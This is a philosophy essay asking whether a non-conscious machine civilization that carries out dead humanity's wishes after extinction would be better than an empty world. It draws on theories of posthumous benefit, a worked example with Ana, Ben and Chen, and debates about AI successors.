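If such a civilization can have duties all the same, it has few excuses for neglecting them. The cost to the person with the debt normally limits what a benefactor can demand, and a machine that feels nothing suffers nothing by working for a thousand years. But this helps less than one might expect. Suppose that an agent who ignores the dead makes the outcome worse by 10, and one who does its duty merely avoids this. The indifferent successor ignores them, the faithful successor does not, and the plain ending contains no agent at all. Then

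F − I = 10, I − P = −10, and F − P = 0.

Being faithful is better than being indifferent, but no better than leaving the world empty.

Alternatively, the last people may owe the debt, and the successor may settle it for them. Suppose a woman owes her friend money, sets up monthly payments and dies the next day. The bank's computer owes the friend nothing, but its payments still clear the woman's debt. If the computer fails, the friend goes unpaid although the woman did nothing wrong. In the same way, the last generation might do everything it could to honour past sacrifices, yet succeed only if the successor survives.

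But the friend is alive to spend the money. When the creditors are dead as well, it is harder to see why payment matters unless it is good in itself for their sacrifices to have been more worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard come close to saying this when they write that it would always be better for a sacrifice to become more worthwhile. If so, the two endings could differ in value even if nobody in either does anything wrong.

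The successor would still have to make past sacrifices more worthwhile. On Kaczmarek and Beard's account, future people do this by having good lives. Machines with no experiences cannot have good lives. Imagine that Jeff looks after himself carefully instead of drinking, but dies in a car crash after four months. A computer program then finishes the novel he was writing. Even if the novel is excellent, it does little to make Michael's ten years worth giving up, because Michael wanted to save Jeff.

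Kaczmarek and Beard also mention the great goods that future humans could achieve, and some sacrifices are for things rather than people. A librarian who dies saving the only copy of a poem from a fire may have done it for the poem as much as for its readers. If a successor preserves the poem, part of what she died for survives. But this stretches Kaczmarek and Beard's account, which requires a beneficiary, and most people who gave their lives for posterity were presumably thinking of people.

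### Progress and perpetuation

A person can want to carry on human projects without thinking that she owes it to the dead. Philosophy Talk's *Intergenerational Obligations and the Rope of Lives* describes someone who sees her life as part of a rope joining past lives to future ones and commits herself to extending it. Neglecting that commitment can then be wrong even if it harms nobody. But the commitment binds her because she made it, and in both endings no one is left to make one after humanity dies out.

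Knutzen tries to turn Bennett's preference into a reason that others could share. He is sceptical about debts to the dead, and he rejects Ord's suggestion that past injustices give us reason to keep humanity going. Knutzen thinks that we should commemorate the victims and make amends if humanity continues, but that these duties are not reasons for it to continue. Similarly, nobody thinks we should have descendants to make sure they don't go hungry. By the same reasoning, the plain ending is no worse for lacking the memorials that a faithful successor would build.

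Knutzen looks instead to goals that make life worth living, and distinguishes two ways an activity can be worth continuing. Something has *perpetuation-value* if it is good to keep it going. Happiness has this value, and so do the traditions Scheffler describes, which people want to preserve. Something has *progress-value* if it is good to complete it or bring it closer to completion. Knutzen's main example is science, which aims at a systematic comprehension of nature and has partly achieved it. He assumes that art has no such goal.

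Progress towards a goal is valuable only if the goal is. Being halfway up a mountain gives a climber a reason to go on only if reaching the top is worthwhile on other grounds, perhaps as an accomplishment. Counting the blades of grass on a lawn is not worthwhile, so a successor would add no progress-value by finishing a man's count.

According to Knutzen, progress has value beyond the well-being it adds. He would find it meaningful for future people to learn how common intelligent life is in the universe, even if scientific discoveries made them no better off. He also compares a long future in which culture hardly develops with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. If people are equally well off on average, the long future contains more total well-being, but the shorter one seems more meaningful.

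Knutzen has in mind the progress of groups. He compares it to a relay race that takes several lifetimes. Only one runner crosses the finishing line, but the whole team wins, including runners who died long before. Early contributors may therefore share in the success, but he thinks it would be narcissistic to care mainly about one's own small contribution. People who contributed nothing can also hope that the group succeeds.

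Progress-value is also bounded, because a project that reaches its goal needs no further work, whereas there can always be more happy people. If humanity finished all its important projects and began no new ones, Knutzen's reason for regretting extinction would no longer apply. He accepts this because he offers that reason as one among several. Similarly, a successor that completed human science in five hundred years would add no more progress-value to it by lasting another billion years.

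### Passing the baton to a machine

Knutzen writes about future human beings continuing the projects of earlier generations, and never claims that machines would do as well. Part of his view seems to apply to machines too. A non-conscious civilization might arrive at a complete theory of nature, although whether it would *comprehend* nature depends on whether machines can understand anything. His claim that progress matters even when it makes nobody better off also seems to support the value of such a successor. But the people in his examples still have lives and know what they have discovered, and removing the extra well-being is a much smaller change than removing the people.

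Knutzen discusses a case closer to the successor's situation. People spread out across the land and hold up lights, forming a pattern that would be beautiful from space. Nobody will see it from there, and taking part does nothing for those who hold the lights. He agrees that this would be pointless. A critic might say the same about scientific progress that adds nothing to anyone's well-being.

Knutzen answers that science differs from the lights because it pursues something of value, is a collective achievement, gives meaning to the lives of those who take part, and is something people can identify with and want to succeed. Understanding nature may be just as worthy a goal when machines pursue it, but the work gives no meaning to their lives, and once humanity is gone, nobody identifies with it or hopes it succeeds. In these respects, the successor's science is more like the lights than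 like human science.

A footnote by Knutzen suggests a basis for a reply. He writes that a collective process might need participants who find it meaningful, though presumably enough of them would do, rather than all. A life can likewise be meaningful despite periods of boredom or doubt. Generations of human scientists have cared deeply about understanding nature. If the successor's work is the last part of the same project, perhaps the scientists' commitment is enough for all of it.

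This is most plausible when people have already done most of the work. If the mathematician has proved all but one case of her conjecture, and machines prove the last one within a week, it seems natural to say that the project people cared about has reached its goal. But if people had just written down the question and machines worked on it for a million years, human commitment would cover only a tiny part of the process, which seems too little to make the whole process meaningful.

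It also matters whether the successor is on the team. Suppose the last runner in the relay collapses and a drone built by her teammates carries the baton over the line. Some people would say the team won, and others that nobody finished the race. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what we mean by "humanity" depends on what we value about humans. Someone who most values our accumulated culture may therefore regard the successor as a teammate, while someone who most values conscious life will regard it as equipment.

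Equipment can still complete a human achievement. If a space probe reaches a distant moon after all its designers have died, their mission has succeeded. The achievement is theirs because they planned the journey and the probe carried out their plan. The example gives less support for crediting humans with an achievement when the successor has to work out nearly everything for itself.

An indifferent successor might also arrive at a complete theory of nature, perhaps because it needed one to move asteroids. If all that matters is that someone reaches the goal, the faithful successor's fidelity adds nothing. Knutzen, however, is concerned with endeavours that people have already begun. Suppose a team of climbers dies just below a summit, and a month later strangers who have never heard of them reach it from the other side. Someone has now climbed the mountain, but the first team's expedition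 is still unfinished. Anyone who thinks it a pity that the expedition is unfinished has a reason to prefer the faithful successor to the indifferent one.

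## What a civilization without consciousness could and could not carry out

Suppose a woman leaves money and instructions for a fountain in her town square. If she only wanted the fountain to exist, machines can fulfil her wish after everybody is dead. But however well they build it, they can't fulfil her wish if she wanted children to splash in it.

Many wishes, like the wish for a fountain, require only that certain events happen. A successor can repair a monument, send a probe to another star, scatter ashes or write the last entry in a dictionary whether or not it feels anything.

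Other wishes can be fulfilled only if conscious beings exist. People want their grandchildren to be happy, readers to laugh at their novels, the sick to be free of pain, and someone to remember them with love. Most people probably care most about wishes like these. Few parents, for example, would choose a well-kept family grave over happy children. A successor could print a novel for a million years and store every detail of its author's life, but nobody would laugh at the novel or love its author. The successor might be able to grow new people from frozen embryos, but then humanity would not be extinct.

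It is harder to say whether a civilization without consciousness could fulfil wishes for knowledge, understanding, art, honour and justice, because philosophers disagree about whether these things require consciousness. A recent event in mathematics shows how easily someone could want one of these things without noticing that she also wants another.

### Settling the Riemann hypothesis and grasping why it is true

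The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, instead of an ordinary paper in English.

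The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. They had confirmed that it proved exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and had run it through several independent checking programs. But McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that no human has read it through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A version in ordinary mathematical prose would not have helped much, since Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at about 60,000 pages.

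People who wanted the hypothesis settled got their wish within a day, but those who wanted somebody to understand why it is true were still waiting. The second wish may well be more common among mathematicians because, according to Williams, they had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Williams also quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

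De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, explain why people rarely had to separate these wishes before. For most of the history of mathematics, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and should give people insight. "Empty" seems too harsh for a result that answers a question people had asked since 1859. But a mathematician who died in 1950 hoping for a proof could hardly have imagined getting the answer and the insight separately, so she had no reason to say which she wanted, and a faithful successor would have to work it out.

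Living mathematicians have already begun to supply the insight, often with AI. McBurnett lists a version of the proof about 58 times shorter and a 265-page exposition that Michael Rubinstein directed and three AI systems wrote. Tao thinks the most valuable stage in a result's life comes when it gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". A successor could continue this work until the proof fitted on twenty pages that any good student could follow. With no students left, whether anyone understood why the hypothesis is true would depend on whether the successor could understand it.

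### Whether understanding needs consciousness

Knowledge seems to demand less than understanding. A sleeping historian still knows when the Battle of Hastings took place, so knowing something does not require consciously thinking about it at the time. One objection is that the historian could wake up and consciously think about the battle, whereas the successor never could. If knowledge requires that possibility, the successor's archives would contain information that nobody knew.

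The best argument that understanding needs consciousness comes from cases where people know something without grasping it. In *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget describes Tara, a twelve-year-old who reads that the sun's volume is 1.3 million times the earth's. She believes this and can calculate with it, but she only appreciates how big the sun is when she finds a scale drawing of the two. The drawing changes her experience but does not improve her calculations. Bourget concludes that, with some qualifications, grasping something means having it in consciousness, while merely knowing it does not require this.

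Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, gives an example closer to the Riemann proof. You have read every step of a proof, and someone you trust has told you it is valid, but you don't see how the conclusion follows. After many more readings, you see it. On this view, a successor with the ideal proof of the Riemann hypothesis would always be in the position you were in before you saw it.

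The rival view is that understanding consists in being good at drawing the right inferences. Bourget attributes versions of it to Grimm, Wilkenfeld and Hills. The best argument for it comes from how we test whether students understand a proof. We ask them to explain it in their own words, to say which step would fail without a certain assumption, and to adapt the method to a new problem. If a student can do all this, it would be odd to require a report of what it felt like before concluding that she understands the proof. Bourget accepts that ability and grasp often improve together. In another of his examples, a philosophy student can recite a definition but can't answer a tricky question about it. Years later she grasps the claim's logical structure all at once and sees the answer.

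Students are conscious, so they can't show whether ability alone would be enough for understanding. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) imagines a chatbot that excels at every possible test, seemingly without any experience. Schools of thought in AI research disagree about whether it understands, which the paper attributes to their different definitions of the word. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) argue in *Understanding without Consciousness* that understanding need not involve conscious experience.

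Bourget would not settle for two definitions, because he thinks cases like Tara's have something real in common that we can discover. But his account also implies that humans understand less than we might think. He suggests that we don't really grasp large numbers, but use symbols and rules to imitate thinkers who would. He also doubts that electrons or galaxies can be among the contents of our experience. If he is right, even an expert's understanding of a long proof in number theory probably consists largely of skills that a machine could have, with some real grasp here and there that the successor would lack.

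The successor can decide what to do without resolving this dispute if it considers why the person wanted understanding. Someone who wanted people to understand the primes so that they could solve further problems wanted the skill, and machines might have more of it than any human. But if she wanted another person to feel what she felt when a proof made sense to her, only a conscious being would do, whichever definition of understanding is correct. Knutzen's hope for a systematic comprehension of nature could be either kind of wish.

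### Art, honour and justice

A successor could write symphonies and perform them every evening, but it might not be able to appreciate them. A composer cares mostly about how the music sounds, and a machine that registers every note without hearing anything seems to miss that. Appreciation also involves judgement, however. A critic with a headache may feel unmoved all evening and still recognise that the slow movement is a masterpiece and explain why. But the critic hears the music, and learned to judge it by being moved on other evenings. The case for requiring consciousness therefore seems stronger for appreciation than for understanding, and a composer who wanted an audience would not get one from the successor.

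Honouring people seems to depend less on feeling. A city can honour a dead doctor by naming a street after her even if the councillors feel nothing, and a bored soldier who salutes at a memorial still honours the dead. This suggests that honour is conduct with a public meaning, which machines could carry on. But a loudspeaker that plays a eulogy every morning in an abandoned cemetery honours nobody. Unlike the loudspeaker, the soldier understands whom he is saluting and why, and he belongs to a community that admires them. A sophisticated successor might judge merit better than the soldier. It could honour people if that requires only such judgement and the conduct that expresses it, but not if someone, somewhere, must feel admiration.

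A non-conscious successor could likewise carry out some parts of justice but not others. Suppose a man was hanged for a murder he did not commit, and died wanting his name cleared. A court of machines could re-examine the evidence, find him innocent and annul the verdict. Arguably this is all justice requires, because he was owed a correct verdict, and a judge's feelings don't make a verdict any better. The opposing argument is that the community that condemned him must clear his name itself, as a way of admitting to him that it was wrong. Machines could correct the record on that community's behalf, which would fulfil his wish if he cared about the record, but not if he wanted remorse, which they can't feel. The successor also couldn't compensate his family or punish the real murderer, because they are all dead.

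### Wishes that lose their point

A woman endows a children's hospital and asks that it stay open forever. After humanity's extinction, machines could change the sheets on the empty beds and replace the medicines as they expired. They would be following her instructions exactly, but it is hard to believe they would be doing anything she wanted.

It also seems wrong to say that closing the hospital would frustrate her wish. She wanted sick children to get treatment, and no sick child is going without it. Her wish has lapsed, like Parfit's wish to swim at moonrise if he still wants to by then, so it counts neither for nor against the successor. She would have been horrified to learn why the beds were empty, but that is because she also wanted children to live, and the extinction frustrates that wish in both endings.

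Courts have long been able to redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible or impracticable. This doctrine is called *cy-près*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". For example, Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. The United States abolished slavery while his will was still in dispute, and in 1867 the highest court of Massachusetts directed the money towards helping freed people in the South.

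Judges traditionally redirect a charitable gift only if the donor had a general charitable intention, and not just an attachment to one scheme. They may also refuse when the original purpose is still workable, even if the money could do more good elsewhere. In 1986 a Californian court refused to let a trust for Marin County, one of the richest in the state, spend its money in poorer counties nearby, although the trust had grown far beyond what the donor could have expected.

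A successor could easily apply the doctrine to wishes that events alone can fulfil. If the quarry that supplied the cathedral is exhausted, it can find similar stone. The hospital is harder, because continuing research into childhood leukaemia or preserving all human medical knowledge would keep the donor's means and abandon her purpose. The Massachusetts court did the reverse, changing the means to keep helping the people Jackson had cared about. English law also requires a charity to benefit the public, and here there is no public. The successor would probably serve the donor best by closing the wards. If she was also proud of founding the hospital and wanted people to know that it had existed, the successor could preserve the building and the records, but nobody would learn about the hospital from them.

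### What the dead meant, and what they would have come to want

Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts unread, but Brod published them after Kafka's death in 1924. Brod had told Kafka that he would refuse, and he argued that Kafka would have chosen another executor if he had been determined to have them burned. Brod may have been right, and many people would excuse him even if he was wrong, because readers gained *The Trial*. The successor has no readers to consider and would have to decide only what Kafka wanted, so it would need better evidence than Brod had before ignoring a clear instruction.

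Some instructions are based on mistakes. Suppose a botanist asks for a shrub to be planted around a rare moss to shelter it, not knowing that the shrub's roots will kill the moss. A faithful successor would protect the moss rather than follow her request literally.

The successor's task is less clear when the mistake concerns what is worth wanting. Suppose a man asks for a statue of a general he admires, but would have been ashamed of the request if he had read the general's letters. Asker's condition doesn't exclude this wish, because the man never abandoned it. Perhaps the successor should work out what he would have wanted after reading the letters. But it could also work out what he would have wanted after a better education, or after five hundred years of reflection, and the further it goes, the less the answer has to do with him. A reasonable limit would be to correct only the mistakes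 that he would have recognised by his own standards. Some people would then still get statues that nobody should have wanted. This limit also leaves a great deal to interpretation, and while a widow will usually object if an executor misreads her husband's will, nobody would be alive to correct the successor.

People's wishes also conflict. Given a billion years, a successor could settle many disputes about scarce resources by building both things people wanted. That doesn't help if two faiths each wanted the same hill for themselves alone, or if a thousand poets each wanted to be the most celebrated of their century. The successor could give priority to the strongest wishes, grant them in turn or draw lots, but some people would still not get what they wanted.

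People's wishes may conflict over the successor itself. Some people would hate machines running the earth after us, and the plain ending gives them what they want. A faithful successor could perhaps satisfy some of them by working on other planets, but it could satisfy those who wanted no machines to outlast us only by switching itself off. Their wishes count against the successor in the comparison, even if most people would have welcomed it.

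### Getting one's wish by luck

Suppose a man wanted his ashes scattered at sea. In one case, a machine finds his instructions and carries them out. In another, a flood sweeps the urn out to sea, where it breaks open. On the standard desire theory, his wish is fulfilled equally in both cases.

For many wishes this seems right. Someone who wanted a row of trees along a road loses nothing if the trees seed themselves. But some people want others to act on their wishes, and that can't happen by luck. If the wind happened to carve a dead poet's name into a cliff, the carving would not honour her. Likewise, a man who wanted his family to respect his will would not get his wish if a flood accidentally produced the same result.

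Carrying out a wish differs from fulfilling it by luck, but the difference need not involve any feeling. The machine scattered the man's ashes because he had asked, and would have buried them if he had asked for that instead, whereas the flood would have taken the urn whatever he wanted. In this sense a successor without consciousness can act on a person's behalf. It can't act out of affection, the way Dorsey's Joan presumably did when she finished Albert's work in physics, and that would matter to someone who wanted his friends to do something out of love for him.

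How much a faithful successor adds, compared with an indifferent one, also depends on luck. An indifferent successor might complete physics for its own reasons, but Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) suggests that art and music, unlike physics, might have no place in a civilization built around a single goal. If a wish fulfilled by luck is as good as one fulfilled any other way, a physicist who simply wanted the laws of nature worked out has little need of a faithful successor. The linguist needs one much more, because no other civilization would have a reason to finish her dictionary.

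## From 2014: ranking a faithful successor against a plain ending

People who write about machine successors mostly ask what the machines would be like, and rarely ask what would become of work like the linguist's. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society more intricate and intelligent than anything on earth today, in which no being was conscious or had a welfare that mattered morally. He described it as a place of economic miracles "with nobody there to benefit", and compared it to a Disneyland with no children.

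The faithful successor would be a society of this kind. But Bostrom was describing the society's own members, and his description leaves open whether its work could benefit people who died before it began.

### Successors judged on their merits

Derek Shiller's 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argued that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can build artificial creatures with much better lives. Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves if future generations would lose far more than we gained, even if our choice also determined which people came to exist. Shiller could find no good reason to accept this but deny that we should greatly improve future lives when we would sacrifice little. In his view, human lives are far from ideal, and the land and energy they use could support better artificial ones. He ruled out forcing extinction on anyone.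 Humanity could dwindle over several generations, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company.

Shiller assumes that the artificial creatures would be conscious. If they were not, most people would say there were no better lives to make room for. In his argument, human wishes only limit how the replacement may happen. He thinks our wish for human beings always to be around is understandable, but finds no weighty justification for it. By that standard, the wish for human projects to continue would not be a reason to build a successor either, unless continuing them gave somebody a better life.

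In *After The Humans Are Gone*, Dietrich wanted machines to inherit more from us. He proposed that we build machines that kept human art, science and morality but lacked our evolved tendency to cruelty, and that we then go extinct. One objection was that machines with a purely scientific outlook would feel no wonder, and so would create neither art nor profound science. Dietrich replied that the unsolved problems of philosophy would make them feel wonder. A non-conscious successor could not feel it, even if it worked on the same problems.

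Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed artificial successors as an insurance policy, for use only if a pandemic or runaway climate change destroyed humanity anyway. This is much closer to the faithful successor's situation. *AI Successors Worth Creating*, a commentary on their proposal, asks how valuable the resulting world would be if the machines were not conscious. It describes systems like AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, and equivalents in science, morality and culture, all advancing their fields with no conscious observer. The commentary expresses doubt that such a world would contain much value. That doubt seems reasonable, but nobody in the example had wanted these things done, so the example tests whether a civilization's activity has value rather than whether fidelity to humanity's wishes does.

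The same is true of a debate that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, began in 2018 by asking when we should be happy to hand the universe to an AI that did not share our aims. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that did what people wanted. He warned that caring about an AI's welfare is different from welcoming whatever it chooses to do. He guessed, with great uncertainty, that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might recover a quarter of the value we would lose by building them. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people who expect such a future to be nearly worthless often have in mind the stereotype of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Both discussions are about I − P, the value of having an indifferent successor rather than nothing,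 and not about F − I, the value of fidelity.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, hoped a successor would have art, curiosity and distinct individuals rather than a hive mind, among other things. He gave particular weight to consciousness, writing that its permanent disappearance would feel like a loss, "maybe a total loss". He also cared about how the successor took over. If an advanced alien fleet came to kill us and take the earth, he would want humanity to fight, however impressive the aliens were, because people have rights to life, liberty and property. His concern about the takeover gives no reason to prefer either the plain ending or the faithful successor, since people die from the same cause in both.

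Forethought, a research organisation, presents a case for handing decisions over to AIs on the grounds that they would make much better ones than we do. It argues that locking in something close to current human values would probably miss almost all possible value. A faithful successor is an extreme example of this lock-in, because it follows instructions from people who can no longer revise them.

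By 2025 the idea that AI should replace humanity had a following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a September 2025 symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor". Its organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be the best one to carry it. By this standard a non-conscious successor would be a disaster, because consciousness would end. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, instead puts his faith in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence. A non-conscious civilization might satisfy him, but no more so for fulfilling humanity's wishes.

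A researcher from a large AI company told Vox reporter Sigal Samuel that he would accept human extinction because AIs have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. This view comes closer to valuing fidelity, but an AI could learn from people's writing without carrying out the wishes expressed in it.

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, is unusual in appealing to the creators' own lives. He argues that making artificial offspring could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after our deaths. This would benefit the creators, as the completed dictionary might benefit the linguist. But the benefit depends on human-like lives continuing, and it is doubtful that a civilization without experiences contains any.

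None of these writers argues that a non-conscious successor would be worth having because it did what the dead had wanted. The argument for that view has to come from the debate about posthumous benefit.

### The dominance argument

One argument for preferring the faithful successor avoids having to weigh one person's gain against another's loss:

1. Some of the dead are better off if a faithful successor follows them than if nothing does.
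2. None of the dead are worse off.
3. Nothing else about the outcome is worse.
4. If one outcome is better for some people, worse for nobody and no worse in any other way, it is better overall.
5. So the ending with the faithful successor is better than the plain ending.

Hedonists and concurrentists reject the first step. On theories that allow posthumous benefit, the step requires only one person with the right kind of wish, such as the mathematician whose special cases lead to a proof. Some of the many billions of people who have lived must have had such a wish.

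The third step is open to doubt. If wild places have value whether or not anyone sees them, machines that quarry stone for cathedrals destroy some of it, even if a careful successor leaves most of the universe alone. The successor could also add value if agents that have goals but no experiences matter. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers whether to care about such agents, and is more inclined to care about non-conscious aliens than about corporations. This value would come from the successor achieving its own goals, rather than from its fidelity to humanity.

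In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that is better for some people and worse for nobody. Few people would deny that such a change makes things better, but the principle doesn't apply if even one person loses. In Tomasik's example, a callous billionaire walks past a homeless girl in the cold. Most of us think he should buy her a coat, but this would not be a Pareto improvement, because he would rather keep his money. The dominance argument therefore depends heavily on its second step.

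### Who would be worse off?

When people's wishes conflict, the successor can fulfil one side's wish without leaving the other side worse off than in the plain ending. If it gives a disputed hill to one of two faiths, the other faith is no worse off, because in the plain ending neither gets the hill. The other faith is worse off only if its members also wanted their rivals not to have it.

The successor is worse for people whose wishes it defeats but the plain ending fulfils. Since nobody does anything in the plain ending, these are mostly wishes that something should *not* happen. One man, for example, wanted his letters to stay unread. Tomasik mentions deep ecologists, who want nature left untouched even if no human is around to see it. A faithful successor can respect many such wishes by leaving things alone, but it cannot respect the wish that there be no successor.

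Vox says most people are "definitely not okay" with AI replacing humanity, though it cites no survey. Even if this is true, most of them are presumably objecting to humanity dying out, or to someone deliberately causing it, and here humanity dies out in either case. A person's wishes count against the successor only if she wants no machines to outlast us even if we are going to disappear anyway. Someone who opposes machines replacing us might not mind one carrying out our wishes after we are gone.

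Some people would mind, however, perhaps because they find it grotesque for machines to go on holding human festivals or believe the dead should be left in peace. On the Unrestricted Theory, which counts all of a person's desires, these people are worse off if the successor follows.

Most of these wishes don't count under the Success Theory. A wish that machines should not run the earth is about the earth's future, just as the stargazer's hope was about the future of her species. If the stargazer gains nothing when probes reach the stars, then people who simply dislike the idea of machine heirs lose nothing when some appear.

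But suppose a woman gives up a comfortable career and spends thirty years campaigning against any machine that could outlive its makers. If a faithful successor then outlives everyone, her life's work has failed. Her desire is about her own life and she worked hard to achieve her aim, so theories that count the engineer who designed the stargazer's probes as better off for succeeding should also count her as worse off for failing.

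One such campaigner is enough to defeat the second step, and any society able to build a faithful successor seems likely to have some. The dominance argument therefore succeeds only for populations in which nobody has an important stake in preventing machine heirs. For other populations, we have to weigh gains against losses.

Tomasik describes weighing conflicting wishes by their strength. In one example, Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. If they are the only two beings in the universe and Dorothy cares twice as much, Tomasik concludes that it is better if nobody builds the towers. By the same reasoning, the successor ranks above a plain ending if the wishes it fulfils are stronger in total than those it defeats.

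### Ana, Ben and Chen

This example uses invented numbers to show how the theories differ. Three people each have a life worth 100, leaving aside the one wish each has about what happens after their death. If a theory counts that wish, fulfilling it adds 10 to the value of the person's life, and not fulfilling it subtracts 10.

Ana has worked for decades on her own conjecture and wants her work to lead to a proof. Ben wants happy grandchildren, but has none when humanity dies out. Chen wants no machine heirs, though he has never done anything about it.

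The faithful successor builds on Ana's work to prove the conjecture, while the indifferent one never works on it. For scale, the last column of the table shows a case in which Ana, Ben and Chen die as before but humanity survives. In that case, mathematicians use Ana's work to find the proof, Ben has happy grandchildren, and no machines replace people. The totals include only Ana, Ben and Chen.

| Theory | Plain ending | Indifferent successor | Faithful successor | Humanity survives |
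|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Concurrentism | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Unrestricted Theory | 290 | 270 | 290 | 330 |
| Success Theory | 290 | 290 | 310 | 310 |

Hedonism gives 300 in every case because the three people have the same experiences. Concurrentism also gives 300 in every case, because none of them still has the wish when the time comes to fulfil it.

On the Unrestricted Theory, all three wishes count. The plain ending fulfils Chen's wish and defeats the other two, so the total is 300 + 10 − 10 − 10 = 290. The faithful successor fulfils Ana's wish and defeats Ben's and Chen's, which also gives 290. The endings are equally good overall, but Ana is 20 better off with the successor and Chen is 20 worse off.

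The indifferent successor fulfils nobody's wish, so the total is 270. In the notation used earlier, F − I is 20 and I − P is −20. Fidelity adds value on this theory, but the faithful successor only ties with the plain ending because Chen loses as much from the presence of any successor as Ana gains from its fidelity.

On the Success Theory, only Ana's wish counts, because only hers is about the wisher's own life. The total is 290 if nobody proves her conjecture and 310 if the faithful successor does. Chen's dislike of machines makes no difference. If he had spent his life campaigning to prevent machine heirs, his wish would count too, and the plain ending and the faithful successor would both total 300.

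We can use an objective list theory to rank the two outcomes only once we know what is on the list. If achievement is on it, and a completed achievement adds 10 while an incomplete one subtracts nothing, the plain ending totals 300 and the faithful successor 310. The extra 10 counts only if the proof is partly Ana's achievement.

The rows are rival accounts of how well the same three lives went, so averaging them would be a mistake. The average would not represent any of the theories, and the numbers do not indicate how likely each theory is to be true.

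The last column shows that, according to the Success Theory, the faithful successor is as good for Ana, Ben and Chen as human survival. The table leaves out everybody born later, so this result is less absurd than it sounds. If humanity survived and a thousand new people had lives worth 100 each, their well-being would total 100,000. Those who think that more good lives make an outcome better will count this sum in favour of survival. Bennett, who held that nobody misses out by never being born, would not treat its absence as a loss. On either view, the new people's happiness is not a benefit to Ana, and the faithful successor provides none of it.

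A general formula makes it easier to see what matters for larger populations. Let A be the total weight of the wishes that only the faithful successor fulfils, and C the total weight of those that only the plain ending fulfils. If frustrating a wish is as bad as fulfilling it is good, then

F − P = 2(A − C).

In the example, A and C are both 10 on the Unrestricted Theory. On the Success Theory, A is 10 and C is 0. Ben's wish isn't counted in either because both endings defeat it, and the same is true of most people's wishes for living descendants.

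When many people have mild wishes, the Unrestricted Theory can oddly make the ranking depend mainly on passing opinions and hardly at all on the people who devoted their lives to something. Suppose a million strangers read about Ana's conjecture and mildly hope for a proof. If each hope has a weight of 0.01, together they add 10,000 to A, a thousand times as much as Ana's own wish. A million people who felt slightly uneasy about machine heirs would have the same effect on C. Tomasik worries about a related kind of double counting, in which helping one person also counts as a benefit to all the others if everyone cares about everyone else. The Success Theory largely avoids this, because it leaves out the strangers' hopes.

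### From better for Ana to a better world

Even if the proof is better for Ana and worse for nobody, it doesn't immediately follow that the world is better. *The Time Relative Account of Interests* explains that most versions of utilitarianism treat well-being as the only good consequence. These versions can conclude that the world is better if they also assume that the total should include the well-being of past people.

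In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether preference utilitarians, who judge an act by how well it fulfils people's preferences, should count past preferences. If they value only the pleasure of experiencing fulfilment, they can ignore past preferences, but they must also ignore a father's wish that his daughters be happy whether or not he knows they are. If they value fulfilment itself, a past preference seems to count as much as a present one of equal strength.

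Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks this second option has a serious drawback. In his example, Tom has inherited his childhood home and doesn't care whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours one. If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom should keep the house and frustrate his living sister for the sake of an opinion she no longer holds.

Rønnow-Rasmussen's next case resembles the present comparison. You must choose which of two existing worlds will continue: one where living beings get the experiences they want, or one where everyone has died but the things they wanted exist. If the preferences of the dead are strong enough, a theory that gives those preferences full weight ranks the second world higher, which he finds hard to accept.

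Most people will agree with him, but his example sets the dead against the living, and neither the plain ending nor the ending with the faithful successor has any living people to neglect. We can reject his second world and still think that a world where everyone has died is better if it contains what they wanted. The example of Tom's sister also tells us little about the dead, because she changed her mind, which the dead cannot do.

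Rønnow-Rasmussen considers giving past preferences less weight than present ones, but rejects the idea because he finds no justification for the discount. Unless the discount reduces the wishes of the dead to nothing, it does not change how the two endings rank. If every such wish counts for a hundredth as much, the faithful successor is better by 0.2 instead of 20 on the Success Theory, and the endings still tie on the Unrestricted Theory.

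He also considers counting past preferences only when they do not compete with present ones. After extinction there would be no competition, so the wishes of the dead would count. He objects that on G. E. Moore's view of intrinsic value, something good in itself in one situation must be good in itself in every situation. This is a problem for the proposed rule, but not for the view that the wishes of the dead always count and the needs of the living usually outweigh them.

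One participant in the online discussion *What we owe the past* holds that our only reasons to respect past preferences are instrumental. Partridge similarly based respect for wills on the needs of the living. Such reasons would no longer exist once humanity was extinct.

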